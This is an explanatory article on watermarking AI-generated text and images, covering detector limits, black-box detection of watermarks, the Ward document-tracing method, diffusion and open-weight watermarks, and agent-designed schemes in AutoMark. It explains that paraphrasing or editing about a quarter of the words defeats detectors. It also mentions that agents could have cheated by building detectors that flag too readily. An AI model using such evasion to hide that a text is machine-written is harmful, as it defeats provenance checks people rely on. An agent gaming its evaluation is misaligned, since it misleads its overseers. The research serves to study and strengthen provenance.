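Anthropic says its watermark works poorly on short passages and is sparser where the model has little choice of words, as in factual statements and most code. If Claude only corrects someone's grammar, there may be too few changes to detect. Light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but a full rewrite will. The watermark cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. On its help page, Anthropic warns that a detected mark "is not fully conclusive" and that the lack of one does not mean a person wrote the text.

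Anthropic's detector is in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some businesses. Most potential attackers therefore cannot use it to check their results, and attackers in the main 2024 experiments had no detector access either. Restricting access gives little protection against scrubbing, since Milis and colleagues found that plain rephrasing removes watermarks without a detector.

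OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (October 2026) calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026) reports that the company's detector finds about 80% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, at a target false positive rate of 1%, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. Such edits require no knowledge of the watermark's rules. The 1% target is ten times the highest rate that Jovanović's team considered practical in 2024, and a stricter threshold would catch fewer passages.

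## Watermark tests and new watermarks

After the stealing study, Jovanović and his colleagues at ETH Zurich developed new watermark tests and extended watermarking to images and other kinds of language model. He was first author of the papers on tracing documents and on images. Thibaud Gloaguen was first author, and Jovanović a co-author, of the papers on black-box watermark detection, diffusion language models and open-weight models.

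### Detecting a watermark without the key

Some researchers expected that users would be unable to notice non-distortionary watermarks, which preserve the model's average word probabilities. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, tested whether this was true in practice. The outsider in their study can only send prompts and read replies, without seeing the model's probabilities or changing its settings. They wrote a statistical test for each of three families of watermark:

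- With green-list schemes, when the model picks a word from a short list, its preference shifts with the words just before the choice, whatever came earlier in the sentence.
- Fixed-sampling schemes replace the model's random draws with a secret sequence of numbers and start each reply at a random point in it. A prompt can therefore have only as many different replies as there are starting points.
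- Cache-augmented schemes switch the watermark off when the same preceding words recur. The model's preferences can then differ between the first use of those words and later ones.

The effect is easiest to calculate for fixed sampling. With K starting points, the expected number of different replies to n identical prompts is

K × (1 − (1 − 1/K)^n).

If K is 256, sending the same prompt 1,000 times produces about 251 different replies. An unwatermarked model would produce almost 1,000, as long as the prompt leaves room for variety and the replies are long enough.

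The team tried the tests on seven open models, with and without watermarks. Each test's median result over repeated runs was positive only when the model carried a watermark from the matching family. At OpenAI's prices at the time, the most expensive test would have cost less than $3 on average.

They then tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The lowest of the nine p-values was 0.135, so they found no evidence of a watermark from any of the three families. The models may still have had one, because the tests can miss a watermark and a provider might use an entirely different design. The team also queried the models through their programming interfaces, whereas Google's May 2024 announcement covered the Gemini app and website. After Google published SynthID-Text, the team found that their approach also worked on it.

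Undetectable watermarks may still be possible. One existing scheme has been mathematically proven undetectable, but Gloaguen and his co-authors considered it impractical. They built a simpler scheme on similar ideas, and its watermark was harder to notice but also weaker.

### Ward: tracing the use of documents

Many AI systems look up documents before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If a news site suspects that such a system is using its articles without permission, it could ask the system about a fact from one of them, but a correct answer proves little if other outlets reported the same fact.

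Jovanović, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *Ward*, proposed that the owner watermark the documents before publishing them. The method has three steps:

1. The owner uses a watermarked language model to rephrase each document, and publishes the new version.
2. The owner asks the suspected system an open-ended question about each document.
3. The owner pools the answers and runs the watermark detector on all of them together.

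If the system has looked up a watermarked article, its answer tends to reuse some of the wording and so contains slightly more green tokens than chance would produce. One answer is usually too short to prove anything, but small excesses add up. To reach a given z-score, the pooled answers need a green share of at least

γ + z × √(γ(1 − γ)/N),

where N is the total number of tokens and γ is the share expected by chance. The team used γ = 0.25 and required z = 4. A single 400-token answer would then have to be 33.7% green. For 100 such answers, 25.9% is enough.

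As in ordinary detection, z = 4 means about one false accusation in 30,000, provided that the pooled tokens behave like independent draws and that the watermark can only have come from the owner's documents. To help meet the first condition, the detector counts each repeated combination of words only once, since repeats of a stock phrase are not independent evidence. To help meet the second, the owner has to write the questions from the original, unwatermarked documents. When the team based questions on the watermarked versions, the wording leaked into the answers and false positives rose sharply.

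To test Ward, they needed documents that no model had seen in training and that overlapped as news reports do. They had four language models write articles about fictional events, in groups of four that shared their main facts. The collection, FARAD, has 3,591 groups. The simple method of asking about facts unique to one document worked perfectly when each story appeared only once, but was extremely unreliable when all four versions were present.

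Ward was right every time in the main experiment, which used 200 protected documents, three language models and two sets of system instructions, one of which told the model not to repeat its sources word for word. The weakest correct detection had a p-value of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The lowest p-value among systems that had not used the documents was 0.0014, more than 40 times the detection threshold. In further tests, Ward needed at most 80 documents to reach perfect accuracy, at a cost of under $1 for the commercial models. It also worked with a real search component, which found the right article 93.6% of the time.

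The main experiment included only 60 runs in which the system had not used the documents. Zero errors in 60 runs cannot confirm an error rate of one in 30,000, so that figure depends on the statistical argument. Ward also cannot protect articles that are already online. The owner has to accept a paraphrased version, although GPT-4o rated the paraphrases almost as highly as the originals. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, calls Ward "a pioneering method".

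### Moving a text watermark to images

Some image generators, much like language models, produce a sequence of tokens. Each token roughly represents a small patch of the picture, and a decoder turns the sequence into pixels. During his internship at Meta, Jovanović and colleagues added a green-list watermark to these tokens. The watermark slightly changes what the picture shows instead of adding a pattern on top of it.

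Detection is difficult because the detector receives only the picture, which an encoder must first convert back into tokens. Converting text back into tokens recovered 99.5% of the original tokens, but for unedited images from the generator Taming, the figure was only 66%. It fell to 31% after strong JPEG compression and to 1% after a horizontal flip. If the green list depends on the preceding token, each wrong token can also make the detector use the wrong green list for the next one.

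Image encoders and decoders have this trouble because their developers train them to keep an image looking the same after it is converted to tokens and back. Nobody had needed to turn tokens into an image and then recover the same tokens. Flips and crops are especially damaging because they move each part of the picture to a different patch.

The team's first repair was to retrain the decoder together with a copy of the encoder. They decoded the original tokens into a picture, sometimes distorted it, and trained the pair so that the encoder's output came closer to those tokens. A second term in the training loss kept the pictures close to those of the old decoder. They left the image generator and its original encoder unchanged, and used the retrained encoder only for detection. Retraining took two hours on 16 graphics processors for Taming.

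Retraining does not help with flips, large rotations or crops, so the researchers added a second hidden watermark with a different message in each quarter of the image. Software can use the positions of the four messages to work out how someone has moved or turned the image, undo the change and run the main detector. In one example, a flip raised the p-value from 5 × 10⁻³⁸ to 0.66, and undoing the flip restored the original value.

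The table shows the share of Taming's watermarked images that were detected at a false positive rate of 1%. Pixel changes include blur and JPEG compression. In the regeneration attack, another AI model adds noise to the image and then removes it.

| Version | Unedited | Pixel changes | Rotations, flips and crops | Regeneration attack | AI-based compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder and decoder | 99% | 26% | 1% | 43% | 48% |
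| Retrained with distortions | 100% | 92% | 1% | 70% | 79% |
| Retrained, with second watermark | 98% | 83% | 82% | 69% | 80% |

After moderate pixel changes, the second watermark sometimes causes the software to "correct" a rotation or crop that never happened, which scrambles the tokens. The second watermark also handles only crops that keep one corner of the picture. Results were similar overall for two other image generators. The team also compared their method with four watermarks that software adds to finished images. These withstood pixel changes about as well or better, but each was weak against either geometric changes or removal attacks.

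Using the same kind of watermark for text and images also lets a provider test both together. In an experiment with posts that contained text and a picture, the team replaced more and more of the text at random. At the highest replacement level, the detector caught almost none of the posts from the text alone, but over 94% when it also counted the image tokens. However, a badly damaged picture can dilute the evidence from the text.

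They also tried the method on Moshi, a speech model. The detector caught 97% of unedited clips but only 24% after changes such as faster playback, and retraining did not improve on that.

Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues later found that attackers can remove or forge watermarks of this general type (*On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation*, 2026), but they tested Jovanović's version without its second watermark.

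### When a model does not write from left to right

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. This is a problem for a green list that depends on the previous token, because that token may still be blank. In *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) found that the obvious workaround, watermarking a token only when its context is already known, left too many tokens unwatermarked. Jovanović was the third of the paper's four authors.

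Their solution uses the model's own predictions. At every step, the model gives probabilities for the tokens that might fill each blank, so the software can estimate how likely a candidate is to end up green. In the simplest version, where the context is the previous token, it changes the candidate's probability p to a value proportional to

p × exp(δ(A + B)).

A is the probability that the previous token will make this candidate green. B is the probability that the next token will be green if this candidate comes before it. Suppose the previous token is still blank, with a 70% chance of "the" and a 30% chance of "a". If the candidate is green after "the" and red after "a", then A is 0.7. Once the previous token is known, A becomes 1 or 0, as in an ordinary green-list scheme. B has no counterpart in ordinary schemes, where the software cannot take the next token into account.

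The team derived this rule by maximizing the expected share of green tokens while limiting how far the model's probabilities move. The detector is the same as for ordinary text.

They tested two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on 600 prompts. At a false positive rate of 1%, their method detected 99% of the watermarked texts, compared with 49–83% for the workaround. On LLaDA, about 50 tokens provided as much evidence with their method as 350 did with the workaround. Detection remained strong after random edits changed up to 30% of the words, but paraphrasing and translation weakened it, especially in shorter texts.

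The watermark reduced quality somewhat. LLaDA's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.4% to between 53.7% and 56.0%, depending on the settings, and Dream's fell from 50.4% to between 47.0% and 50.1%. Gloaguen and his co-authors acknowledge that the loss may not be negligible for some models.

### Open-weight models

All the text watermarks above depend on software that the provider runs alongside the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave that software out, so the watermark has to be part of the model. One way to do this is to train the model to imitate a watermarked version of itself. But users also modify the models they download. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) introduced "durability" as a requirement, meaning that the watermark should survive common modifications that aren't intended to remove it.

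None of the existing methods met it. The team trained a green-list watermark into Llama 2 7B and measured detection at a false positive rate of 5%. Detection stayed at 98% or more when they stored the model's weights less precisely or deleted up to half of them, because both techniques are designed to preserve the model's behaviour. Averaging the weights equally with those of the unwatermarked original cut detection from 99% to 50%. Training the watermarked model for only 500 more steps on general web text cut it to 35%.

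Even a durable watermark on an open model would reveal less about who is responsible for a text than one on a closed model. Users can make an open model write harmful text that carries a genuine watermark, which would identify the model but not the user.

Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) have since made progress on one of these problems in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, which Jovanović did not co-author. At each training step, they simulate a merge with the original model and adjust the weights so that the merged model still carries the watermark. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. Further training remains a problem, reducing detection from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject the user had trained the model for.

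### AutoMark: AI agents design watermarks

In September 2026, *AUTOMARK* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026) used AI agents to design watermarks. Jovanović is not an author. The agents ran on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each could read papers, write code and run experiments before submitting a scheme to a private set of tests. The next agent continued with all the earlier results. The agents produced 52 schemes, and each of the four agent set-ups cost between $14 and $436.

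An agent could have cheated by designing a detector that flags too many human texts, so the team needed a strict definition of the false positive rate. The usual guarantee is an average over all possible keys, but a provider may use just one key for everything. Gloaguen and colleagues give an example in which the key sorts the vocabulary into 100 random classes, and the detector flags any text whose last token is in the first class. Averaged over all keys, it flags 1% of human texts. But if the provider's key puts the full stop in the first class, the detector will flag most human texts.

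Their stricter rule is that, for any given body of human text, no more than 5% of keys may exceed the promised false positive rate. The configurations they tested of two established schemes, SynthID and computer scientist Scott Aaronson's AAR, failed this check, so some of the schemes' measured robustness came from flagging text too readily. These were the team's own configurations, so the result does not show how often the detectors for Gemini or Claude wrongly flag human text. Multiplying every p-value by 20 fixes the problem, but the detector then misses more watermarked texts.

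The team chose two of the agents' schemes for a separate test with new prompts and different paraphrasing software. On English replies from Llama 3.1 8B, at a false positive rate of 1%, the stronger version of ConcordMark caught 82% of paraphrased texts, compared with 71% for SynthID. When words were replaced with synonyms, it caught 48%, compared with 12% for the best older scheme. The other scheme, RotationFirst, caught slightly fewer unedited texts than the older schemes, but kept the model's replies to the same prompt almost as varied as without a watermark. For a fair comparison with the older schemes, the team did not apply the stricter correction in this test.

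Some of the agents' ideas were new, such as choosing a secret random direction for each request, while others built on known methods. Most of the schemes kept Aaronson's way of choosing tokens. *A unified framework for LLM watermarks*, a February 2026 paper that Jovanović co-wrote, had proved that this way is the best for detection. The AutoMark tests did not cover security, so nobody yet knows whether an attacker could steal ConcordMark or RotationFirst as Jovanović's team stole the green-list schemes in 2024.
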